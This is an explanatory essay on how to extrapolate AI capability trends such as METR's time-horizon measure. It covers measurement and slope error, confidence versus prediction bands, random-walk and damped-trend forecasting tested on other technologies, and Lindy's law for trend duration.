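# Uncertainty in extrapolating AI capability trends

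## What it means to extend an AI capability trend

An AI capability trend is a record of how well successive AI systems do on some measure, plotted against their release dates. To predict what AI will be able to do in two or five years, a forecaster can extrapolate the trend by fitting a curve to the record and extending it past the last observation. In AI, the curve is usually a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. Forecasters disagree about how far to extend that line, and some would not extend it at all.

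The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system has a given chance of completing, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 among frontier models, those at or near the highest measured capability when released.

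### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues first assembled 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measured or estimated how long each takes a skilled person. The tasks range from identifying which of four files is a shell script, which takes three seconds, to making a financial trading tool thirty times faster, which takes eight hours. Skilled professionals spent 2,529 hours attempting most of the tasks. The researchers defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, an average on a logarithmic scale that reduces the effect of a single very slow attempt. They estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable timings. METR (2026) later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks.

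Each AI model then attempts the same tasks, about eight times each, with tools for writing and running code. The researchers mark every run as a success or a failure and fit one logistic curve per model:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The function *σ* turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a task takes exactly *h*, the two logarithms cancel, and the model's chance of success is *σ*(0), or one half. Fitting the curve means finding the *h* and *β* that best match the model's successes and failures. The fitted horizon was 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 and two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019. The same curves give horizons at 80% success,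 which were four to six times shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about two hours. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster. People often misread the horizon as the time an AI spends working, or as the longest task it can complete. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it in the second way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

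Only at the last step does the calendar come in. Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of each model's horizon on its release date *d*:

$$\log h = a + b\,d$$

The slope *b* gives the doubling time, log 2 divided by *b*, which is estimated at 207 days. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons. The method therefore doesn't force the points to fall along a line, and the fact that they do is an empirical result.

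### Log scales, doubling times and percentage scores

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals therefore traces a straight line. This is called a log-linear trend, and it means the quantity itself is growing exponentially. The doubling time measures how fast it grows. Ten doublings multiply the quantity by 1,024.

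A percentage score cannot grow like this for long. A model that gets 40% on a test can double its score only once. Scores tend to start near the minimum, rise steeply and flatten out near 100%, at which point the test can no longer distinguish the better models from one another (benchmark saturation). A time horizon has no built-in maximum, because tasks can be arbitrarily long.

In practice, METR needs longer tasks to extend its trend. By May 2026, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a revision in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

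A subtler problem with the log axis is that equal multiples of human time need not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Calling AI capability itself exponential would require a scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of "better", as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of "hotter". *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no such scale exists. That seems right, and it means that METR's chart supports a claim about human time on a particular set of tasks, but not the claim that AI is getting exponentially smarter.

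The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the AI research group Epoch AI, gets around saturation differently, by combining many benchmarks into a single scale of model capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. It models a score on a benchmark as *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The researchers estimated all of these together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Models that share no benchmarks can still be placed on the same scale, because other models' scores link the benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and adding the same number to every *C* and every *D* leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Frontier capability on this scale rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year, and closely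 tracked the *logarithm* of METR's time horizon. A straight line on the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon.

### Five sources of uncertainty

A line through these points can be wrong in at least five ways, and a forecaster who reduces one kind of error may not reduce the others.

*Measurement error* is error in each plotted point. It has grown as models have exceeded what the tests can measure well. METR's February 2026 estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Even after METR enlarged its task suite, it had only 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). Nguyen and Fithian report that human completion times were missing or invalid for 29% of the 228 tasks, so expert estimates were used instead. Choices of analysis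 also matter more near the top of the suite's range. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing one modelling mistake had cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, while older models' estimates changed less.

*Slope error* is error in the fitted rate of growth. Kwa and colleagues estimated it with a bootstrap, which means resampling the data many times and repeating the analysis on each sample. Their 95% interval for the doubling time ran from 166 to 240 days. This interval is narrow even though the individual points are quite uncertain, because the points share their errors. If the suite contains easy tasks, for example, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the whole line shifts up without changing slope. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found the same pattern in a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error in human timings as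 large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3, yet doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects new models more than old ones would change the slope, however. With the available data, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could cause such an error.

Both of those assume that the trend is a straight line on a log axis. *Curve-choice uncertainty* is doubt about that assumption, and a band around any one curve doesn't include it. METR tried linear and hyperbolic growth, and both fitted badly. A curve that levels off is harder to exclude, because its early stretch looks just like an exponential. METR warns that when such a curve is fitted to early data, small differences in the points can produce very different ceilings.

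The fourth source is *change in the causes of progress*. A trend line that fits past data perfectly can still fail if whatever drove past progress stops or speeds up. Kwa and colleagues list limits on computing power, which could slow the trend, as well as better training of models as agents and the automation of AI research, which would more likely speed it up. Automation may already be doing so. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR recently estimated Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

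Finally, there is the *link from the measure to real work*. METR's 2025 tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most jobs. On real issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, so even the measure of human time depends on who does the task. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam makes a much stronger claim about the gap. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those in Google's. A forecast of the horizon could therefore be exactly right and still mislead readers about what AI does in real work.

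Some of these five are harder to quantify than others. Kwa and colleagues simulated the effect of noisy tasks and noisy timings on their forecast, whose central date for one-month tasks was mid-2029. Their simulation left out future changes in the trend and the question of real-world tasks, which they wrote were "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty".

### Why the slope matters more than the level

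Kwa and colleagues work through an example that shows how differently two kinds of error behave. Start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and ask when AI will reach one month of human work, which is 167 working hours. If *T* is the doubling time, the wait is

$$\text{wait} = T \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{target horizon}}{\text{starting horizon}}\right)$$

The target is 10,020 minutes, about 257 times the starting value, or almost exactly 8 doublings. At 218 days per doubling (the example uses a slightly slower rate than the headline figure of 207 days), the trend reaches the target 4.8 years after o1's release.

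If o1's true horizon was half as long as measured, the wait grows by one doubling, which is 218 days, or 0.6 years. If instead the doubling time is twice as long as estimated, each of the 8 doublings takes 436 days, and the wait grows by 4.8 years.

| Change to the example | Doublings needed | Days per doubling | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 218 | 4.8 years |
| Starting horizon halved | 9 | 218 | 5.4 years |
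| Doubling time doubled | 8 | 436 | 9.6 years |

This is because an error in the level sits inside the formula's logarithm, so it shifts the date by a fixed amount, however far away the target is. Even a tenfold error in o1's horizon would shift the date by only about two years. An error in the slope multiplies the whole wait, so its effect grows as the target gets more distant.

The slope is the most precisely estimated part of METR's chart. A 10% error in the doubling time would move the one-month date by about half a year. A doubling time twice as long as the estimate lies far outside the bootstrap interval, so an error that large would probably come from a change in the causes of progress rather than from noise in the tasks or the timings. Resampling old data cannot detect such a change in advance.

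Horizons have grown faster than in the example. The example's line gives a horizon of about two and a half hours fourteen months after o1's release. Claude Opus 4.6 came out around then, and the lower end of the interval for its horizon is twice that.

### Extend the line, add a band, or stop

A forecaster looking at such a chart has three options. One is to extend the line and read off a date, as in the 4.8-year calculation. The date is easy to check later, but it depends on assumptions about the shape of the curve and the future causes of progress, and it doesn't show how uncertain those assumptions are.

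Another is to extend the line with a band around it. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised the central guess to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours. That range came from combining a fitted trend with a judgment about whether the trend was changing, not from a formula. A band computed from the scatter of past points would have covered only measurement error and slope error, even if it looked the same on a chart.

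A forecaster can also choose not to extend the trend past the last measured model. This avoids any claim about future growth, but the plotted points still contain measurement error, and their relation to real work is still uncertain. A planner who must make a decision about 2028 would then have to extend the trend without the forecaster's help, probably by eye.

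## How wide a forecast band should be: statistical theory and tests on other technologies

Extending an AI trend by eye gives a line with no error band. Statistical theory can supply the band, but its width depends heavily on whether we assume that an unusually good or bad year has a lasting effect on the trend. In the example worked out below, the band for a five-year forecast extends by a factor of about 2 in either direction if such effects are temporary, and 6.4 if they are permanent. The records of other technologies, from transistors to polystyrene, support the wider band, though even that proved too narrow in testing.

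### Confidence bands and prediction bands

Suppose a forecaster has *n* measurements, where *x* is the date of each and *y* is the logarithm of the measured quantity, and fits a straight line by least squares. At some date *x*₀, inside or beyond the data, the line has the value *ŷ*₀. The 95% confidence band at that date is

$$\hat y_0 \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}}$$

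and the 95% prediction band is

$$\hat y_0 \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}}$$

Here *x̄* is the average date and *s* is the standard deviation of the points around the line. The multiplier *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution because *s* is itself an estimate. It is close to 1.96 with hundreds of points, 2.26 with eleven and 3.18 with five.

The formulas differ only by the 1 under the square root, which represents the scatter of the future observation. Chatfield (1998) explains in *Prediction Intervals* that a confidence interval usually concerns a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the true height of the line in 2028, while a prediction interval concerns a future value that is still random at the time of the forecast. With enough data, the confidence band shrinks almost to the line, but the prediction band still extends about two standard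 deviations on each side, because individual points would scatter around even a perfectly known line.

Both bands widen away from the data because of the squared term. A least-squares line always passes through the average date and the average value, so an error in the slope tilts the line around that point. The resulting forecast error is proportional to the distance from that point, so it is small near the centre and dominates far beyond the last observation. A longer record slows the widening because more widely spread dates make the denominator larger.

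METR's bootstrap interval for its doubling time is a confidence interval, because it concerns the slope of the trend line. Forecasting what a model released in 2028 will be able to do requires a prediction band, whose stated coverage applies to each date separately. Chatfield notes that with 95% intervals for several future dates, the chance that at least one observation falls outside its interval is greater than 5%, and often much greater. A band made of such intervals from 2027 to 2031 therefore has less than a 95% chance of containing the whole path.

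### Temporary and permanent shocks

These formulas assume that the points scatter independently around one fixed line:

$$y_t = a + \mu t + e_t$$

The growth rate *μ* is constant, and *e* is a new random error for each observation. Even if this year's best model is at twice the trend value, the forecast for next year is still on the trend line.

In a random walk with drift, growth starts each year from wherever the last year ended:

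$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

The drift *μ* is again the average yearly growth, and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Each year's shock remains in every later value, so the forecast for next year starts from the latest observation, however far that is from the old trend line.

AI data probably contain both temporary and permanent shocks. A task suite that suits one model unusually well inflates that model's score but not the next one's, so the shock is temporary. If a laboratory discovers a better training method, later models also benefit, so the shock is permanent. Either kind can matter for a forecast several months ahead, but permanent shocks matter more over several years because only they accumulate.

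*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) applied the random walk to a generalised version of Moore's law. Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the generalised version, the cost of a technology falls exponentially at a rate that depends on the technology. Analysts had usually fitted a fixed line to the logarithm of cost, but Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons. They relied on this forecasting record because many of their series had only 15 or 20 yearly values, too few for standard tests to determine reliably whether shocks were permanent.

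### Deriving the random-walk band

If *y* is today's value on a log scale, its value *τ* years from now will be

$$y_{t+\tau} = y_t + \mu\tau + \sum_{i=1}^{\tau} n_{t+i}$$

The forecaster doesn't know *μ* and estimates it from the last *m* yearly changes. The average of those changes is simply the total change divided by the number of years, because all the values in between cancel:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}$$

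The forecast is today's value plus *μ̂τ*. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome leaves

$$\text{error} = \tau(\mu-\hat\mu) + \sum_{i=1}^{\tau} n_{t+i}$$

The sum contains *τ* independent shocks with variance *K*² each, so its variance is *K*²*τ*. The estimate *μ̂* is an average of *m* changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*. Multiplying the estimate's error by *τ* multiplies its variance by *τ*², which gives *K*²*τ*²/*m*. Past shocks, which caused the error in the growth rate, are independent of future ones, so the variances add:

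$$\text{Var(error)} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The *τ* inside the brackets comes from future shocks, and more past data cannot remove it. The *τ*²/*m* comes from error in the estimated growth rate. At short horizons future shocks dominate, and the standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of the horizon. The two contributions are equal when the horizon is as long as the past record. Beyond that point the growth-rate error dominates, and the standard deviation grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

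In practice the forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same *m* changes, so Farmer and Lafond use Student's *t* distribution, here with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom, instead of the normal distribution.

### A five-year example

In Farmer and Lafond's data, *K* was 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM memory chips, so 0.3 is a reasonable value for computer hardware. At that value, a shock of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the quantity by 1.35. For a forecast five years ahead based on ten yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error is 0.09 × (5 + 2.5) = 0.675, and the standard deviation is 0.82.

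With 9 degrees of freedom, the *t* multiplier is 2.26, so the 95% range extends 1.86 either way in natural logarithms, or a factor of about 6.4 in ordinary units. A central forecast of 100 therefore has a range from 16 to 640. If the forecaster knew *K* exactly, the multiplier would be 1.96 and the factor about 5.

A fair comparison for the fixed line uses data whose yearly changes vary by the same amount. When points scatter independently around a line, each yearly change includes the errors at both ends, so the changes vary more than the points do. Yearly changes with a standard deviation of 0.3 correspond to points with a standard deviation of 0.3/√2, or 0.21, around the line. With that value and eleven yearly points, the regression formula gives a prediction band that extends a factor of about 2 above and below the forecast after five years.

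| Years ahead | Confidence band, fixed line | Prediction band, fixed line | Prediction band, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 5 | 1.6 times | 2.0 times | 6.4 times |
| 10 | 2.0 times | 2.3 times | 21 times |

After one year the choice between the two models hardly matters. After ten it matters more than anything else in the calculation.

This choice is also easy to get wrong, because a random walk can look much like scatter around a line. Suppose the shocks are permanent, with *K* at 0.3, but the forecaster fits a fixed line to the eleven points. The typical scatter around that line would suggest a standard deviation of about 0.4 for a five-year forecast, while the actual forecast errors would have a standard deviation of 0.91. The gap arises because least squares fits the line to the random drift in the past data, so the past points lie closer to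 the line than future points will.

A forecast that is uncertain by a factor of 6.4 can still be useful when the quantity grows fast. If a time horizon doubles every seven months, a factor of 6.4 is 2.7 doublings, or about 19 months of progress. A forecaster who is unsure of the level in five years by that factor would therefore be unsure of when AI reaches the forecast level by roughly a year and a half either way.

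### How the formula did on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond backtested the formula. They started with cost records for 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, covering chemicals, energy, computer hardware, consumer goods, food and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each technology, they started from every possible year and used only the six most recent annual values (*m* = 5) to forecast every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts. They then divided each error by the *K* estimated at the time, so that they could compare errors for technologies as different as milk and transistors.

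The errors grew with the horizon in nearly the way that *τ* + *τ*²/*m* predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula allowed, at short and long horizons alike. Chance could not explain the gap, so the bands from the simple random walk were too narrow.

Farmer and Lafond traced the excess to persistence. In many technologies a year of faster-than-average progress tends to precede another one, so shocks partly carry over:

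$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

When *θ* is zero, the model is a simple random walk. With *θ* at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at horizons of three to twenty years, and at one and two years the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The errors also followed the Student distribution. In the five-year example, setting *θ* to 0.63 widens the range from a factor of 6.4 to a factor of about 11 in either direction.

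Farmer and Lafond chose a persistence value of 0.63 because it reproduced the forecast errors. When they estimated persistence from the individual cost series, they got 0.25, which the spread of the errors ruled out. It is still impressive that a single value fits twenty horizons, and they point out that there could easily have been no such value. But a forecaster working in, say, 1990 would not have known it and would have drawn narrower bands.

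Farmer and Lafond also used hindsight to select technologies. They dropped 13 that had not improved significantly, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol and refined sugar. They judged improvement on each technology's full record, including years that the backtests then treated as the future. A technology whose costs fell for a decade and then stalled would therefore have been more likely to be dropped. Removing half of the remaining technologies at random barely changed the results, but random removal cannot reveal this problem. The bands describe technologies that kept improving, and forecasters don't yet know whether AI will be one of them.

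Forecasts improved with more history. Errors fell as *m* rose from 4 to 16, by about as much as they should if growth rates are stable over time, even though the backtests include cases where costs changed trend abruptly. This counts against fitting only the last few points of a trend because the older ones seem out of date, although a forecaster with good evidence that the growth rate has changed still has a reason to do so.

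### Typical errors for 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study, used much of the same data and a fixed line. It compared six proposed laws of technological progress on 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. The six included the generalised Moore's law and Wright's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units the industry has ever produced doubles. The researchers fitted each law to all the data before a given year, forecast the years after it, and repeated this for every possible starting year. They analysed 37,745 forecast errors in all.

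Their headline figure, that errors grow by about 2.5% a year, refers to the square root of a logarithmic error. They measured each error as the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the actual cost. The square root of that difference started at 0.16 to 0.19 and rose by about 0.025 a year. In terms of cost, the typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten and a little under 3 after twenty.

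These are typical errors, so they should be much smaller than the 95% ranges in the example. Most of the technologies also changed slowly. Farmer and Lafond found that *K* was 0.02 to 0.15 for most of the chemicals in their own dataset, compared with 0.83 for DNA sequencing. Nagy and colleagues drew dashed lines around their solar power forecast but warned that these were "not confidence limits". Their study measured how far forecasts usually miss but did not test whether a 95% band contains 95% of outcomes.

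Nagy and colleagues disagree with Farmer and Lafond about where a forecast should start. Nagy and colleagues considered starting from the last observation, as a random walk does, but kept to the fitted line, partly because its errors were more stable. This makes errors large from the first year, since the forecast for next year can lie well above or below this year's value. Farmer and Lafond consider this a defect of the fitted line, and their short-range results support that view.

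One of the six laws combined time and production. It fitted past data well but made such large and erratic errors on new data that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. The differences among the other five were small. Wright's law did slightly better than Moore's, and the two were close because production had grown exponentially in almost every case. When production grows at a steady rate, plotting a curve against production gives nearly the same forecast as plotting it against time.

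*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up on the same question, found that when one of the two laws forecast too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that either is right. The same caution applies when a forecast based on plotting AI capability against computing power agrees with one based on plotting it against time, as long as computing power grows at a steady rate.

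### Why computed bands tend to be too narrow

Farmer and Lafond's simple formula gave prediction intervals that were too narrow. Chatfield, reviewing general forecasting practice, reports that this is common, particularly when the forecaster computes the intervals from a formula for a fitted model. The forecaster chose that model because it fitted the data, so the scatter around it understates future errors. The model may also be wrong, and the process may change after the last observation. Chatfield adds that error in the model's parameters, which textbooks often ignore, can matter when there are fewer than about 50 observations. Every frontier AI trend with one point a year has far fewer than that.

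Intervals that are too narrow capture even fewer outcomes further into the future. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) used simulated data to compare conventional methods with AI models trained specifically to forecast time series. The 80% intervals from Google's TimesFM-3 contained 78.8% of outcomes over the first 12 steps and 76.0% over steps 25 to 48. For AutoARIMA, a standard automatic method, coverage fell from 76.0% to 72.0%.

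Those shortfalls are small, but prediction intervals have performed worse on real series without a seasonal pattern, which most resemble AI trends. *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts* tested a cautious method on data from three forecasting competitions. The method's 80% intervals were too wide for the seasonal series in two of the competitions, but its intervals for non-seasonal series were too narrow in all three.

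Forecasters can get the width right. In *The M4 Competition* (2018), which had 100,000 series, the two methods with the most accurate forecasts also produced 95% intervals that contained close to 95% of the outcomes. A forecaster with that many series can learn how large errors usually are. Farmer and Lafond similarly pooled data on 53 technologies. Forecasters don't have that many histories of frontier AI to pool, although backtests on AI benchmarks are a partial substitute.

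### Damped trends

All the bands so far have a straight line at their centre. Forecasters in business often bend the line instead, so that growth slows as the forecast moves further out. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, proposed a simple way to do it:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \ell_t + \left(\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h\right) b_t$$

The level *ℓ* and the growth per period *b* are averages weighted towards recent observations, and *h* is the number of periods ahead. The forecast is a straight line when the damping parameter *φ* is 1. When *φ* is below 1, each period adds less than the one before, so the forecast flattens towards a ceiling.

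Damping has a large effect even when *φ* is close to 1. Without damping, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 380-fold in five years. With yearly damping of 0.9 on the log scale, those five years contain only 3.7 years' worth of growth, and the horizon grows 80-fold. Damping therefore lowers the centre of the forecast by a factor of nearly 5, which is most of the way to the edge of the band in the earlier example.

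Gardner and McKenzie tested damping on 1,001 series that Spyros Makridakis and colleagues had assembled for a forecasting competition. The organisers of these competitions hold back the end of each series and compare each method's forecasts with it. The average error was 16.2% with damping and 18.1% with a linear trend. The errors were nearly equal one step ahead, at 8.3% and 8.7%. The gap was wider eighteen steps ahead, at 21.7% and 24.8%, because the linear trends tended to overshoot.

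The damped trend also did well in later competitions. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, knew of only one empirical study in which another method had beaten it, the M3 competition of 2000. The Theta method won that competition, and it turned out to be equivalent to a forecast with half the slope of the fitted line, so it was also conservative.

Bending the trend line can improve forecasts even though most series don't bend smoothly. Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, offer an explanation that is also useful outside business forecasting. Suppose a trend has a 90% chance of surviving each year and otherwise stops. The expected growth in the fifth year from now is then the current growth times 0.9 to the fifth power, which is the damped formula. The damped curve is therefore an average over futures in which the trend continues and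 futures in which it stops early.

Under that assumption, the trend has a 59% chance of still holding after five years. The undamped line is the most likely outcome, and the damped forecast falls below it because it averages in the other outcomes, which are all lower. A forecaster may reasonably use that average when publishing one number, but a forecast band should be lopsided, with the undamped line well inside it and a long tail of slower outcomes below.

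The case for damping an AI trend is weaker than the competition record suggests. The gains came mainly from erratic quarterly and monthly series. Gardner and McKenzie examined a subset of 111 series by type, and most of the yearly ones had a strong trend. The fitting procedure damped only about a fifth of those, and accuracy was about the same as with a linear trend. When they refitted the method to the 3,003 series of the M3 competition, the fitted model included some damping in 84% or 70% of cases, depending on how they set the starting values. With starting values based on the whole record, the most common model for annual series was an undamped random walk with drift, which Farmer and Lafond also use. Gardner also warns that damping may underestimate growth in strongly trending series.

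These tests mostly concern sales and economic statistics, and they compare damped trends with a straight line in ordinary units. A straight line on a log axis is a far more aggressive forecast because it represents exponential growth. Gardner and McKenzie's formula produces exponential growth when *φ* is above 1, which they called "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting. On that evidence, one would expect log-linear forecasts to overshoot badly.

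Technology trends mostly didn't slow. In Farmer and Lafond's backtests, actual progress was slightly slower than the log-linear forecast at long horizons, but up to eleven years ahead the shortfall was small enough to be chance. They selected technologies that were improving, which biases the result toward continued progress. Even so, technology costs on a log scale resemble AI trends much more closely than spare-parts inventories or quarterly sales do, and they give little reason to damp a forecast of five years or less by default, so a forecaster who expects AI progress to slow needs a reason specific to AI.

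### What carries over to AI

The derivation of the random-walk formula doesn't depend on which quantity is being forecast. If advances in AI build on one another, the errors of a long forecast will accumulate, and a band based on scatter around a fixed line will be too narrow. The numbers that go into the formula are harder to transfer from other technologies to AI.

The size of the shocks matters most. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. A seven-month doubling time is a growth rate of 1.19 a year in natural logarithms, faster than anything in their data, where DNA sequencing improved fastest, at 0.84. Extending their two fitted relations to that rate gives a *K* of 0.57 or 0.92. With the lower value, the five-year range in the example widens from a factor of 6.4 to a factor of about 35 in either direction. This estimate is itself a shaky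 extrapolation. METR's points have stayed close to their trend line so far, which suggests smaller shocks, but a few years of data aren't enough to be sure.

AI trends are also short. METR's first trend covered about six years. With six yearly changes instead of ten, and *K* still at 0.3, the range after five years is a factor of about 10 either way. Under a random walk, the estimated growth rate depends only on the first value, the last value and the time between them, so testing thirty models in those six years would estimate it no more precisely than testing seven. The extra models would help to estimate *K*, but even if they determined it perfectly, the range would only narrow to a factor of about 6.

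The formula can handle irregular release dates if the forecaster scales the variance of each shock to the gap between releases. But when releases are close together, measurement error can greatly inflate the estimate of *K*. Suppose two models come out a month apart, *K* is 0.3 a year, and each model's score has its own error of 0.3. Nearly all of the difference between the two scores is then measurement error. A forecaster who treated such monthly differences as real progress and scaled them up to a year would estimate *K* at 1.5, five times too high, and draw a five-year band that spans a factor of thousands in each direction. Forecasters can avoid this by estimating the shocks and the measurement error separately, for instance by using repeated test runs to estimate the noise in each score.

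Frontier trends often include only models that set a record on release. A model with a lucky score is more likely to set a record than an equally good model with an unlucky one, so the plotted scores tend to be somewhat too high. A constant bias would raise the trend line without changing its slope. But developers now release more models, which makes the line steeper because the best of ten noisy scores is luckier on average than the best of two. With an error of 0.3 per score and equally capable models, going from two models a year to ten raises the expected record by about a third. That is less than half a doubling over several years in which the horizon doubled many times, so it can explain very little of METR's slope. It would matter much more for a measure that grows slowly.

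Selecting only record-setting models also changes what the band describes, because their scatter around the trend line indicates where the next record-setter might fall. Most new models don't set records, and many will land below the band even if the forecast is exactly right. To score the forecast fairly, a judge has to compare it only with the best model available at the target date.

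## Reasons to expect a trend to continue or to change

The formulas for forecast bands assume that whatever produced a trend will continue to produce it. Trend extrapolation "assumes continuity", as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND. This assumption combines three claims, any of which could be false even if the other two are true.

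### Level, slope and causes

In a log-linear trend, log *y* = *a* + *bt*, *no jump in level* means that *a* stays constant, so no breakthrough or setback multiplies the results of all later systems by a fixed factor. *No change in slope* means that *b*, and therefore the doubling time, stays constant. The claim about *causes* is that the inputs behind the slope, such as computing power, money, data and research effort, keep growing as they did before.

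Suppose time horizons double every seven months and a laboratory finds a method that quadruples them once. Horizons then stay 14 months ahead of the earlier trend. If the method instead halves the doubling time, horizons after 14 months are four times as long as the earlier trend implied, and after five years they are about 380 times as long.

Causes relate to the slope less directly. In the simplest model, each cause contributes separately:

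$$b = \varepsilon_1 g_1 + \varepsilon_2 g_2 + \dots$$

Here *g* is the yearly growth of one cause on a log scale, and *ε* is how much the logarithm of the measure rises per unit of that growth. The trend's slope can stay the same when one cause stops contributing, if another grows faster to make up for it. The slope can also fall while every cause grows as before, if further increases in computing power or data have less effect than earlier ones. Evidence that data-centre construction will continue therefore supports the expectation that the trend will continue, but doesn't establish it.

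### How long an unexplained trend should last

One argument for expecting a trend to continue requires almost no knowledge of its causes. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander proposes Lindy's law as the default for trends that nobody fully understands. Under this law, a trend is expected to last about as long again as it already has. Alexander gives the example of a geyser with a sign showing the time since its last eruption. Someone who knows nothing about geysers can still infer that an eruption within the next hour is very unlikely if the sign shows 100,000 years, and quite likely if it shows ten minutes.

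Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and gives it a 22% chance of lasting less than another two years. The figure comes from a Pareto distribution, under which a trend that has lasted *t* years lasts at least *s* more with probability

$$P(\text{at least } s \text{ more years}) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

For *t* = 7 and *s* = 2, that is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of an earlier end.

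Setting *s* equal to *t* gives a probability of one half, so seven more years is the median. Alexander also writes that the trend should last another seven years "on average", and for this distribution that is wrong if it refers to the mean. The mean remaining life is the area under the survival curve:

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{7}{7+s}\,ds = \infty$$

The chance of surviving shrinks so slowly that very long durations make the mean infinite.

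*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives a version of Lindy's law based on the mean, which requires a distribution in which long durations are rarer. If the mean remaining life equals the present age, the survival probability is the square of the one above. The chance that AI's trend ends within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, nearly double the 22% from the earlier version. The median remaining life is 2.9 years.

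Alexander's version of Lindy's law gives the trend a 58% chance of lasting another five years, close to the 59% from Gardner and McKenzie's damped trend with a 10% risk of stopping each year. Over twenty years, the chance is 26% under Lindy's law and 12% with the damped trend, because the risk under Lindy's law falls as the trend ages.

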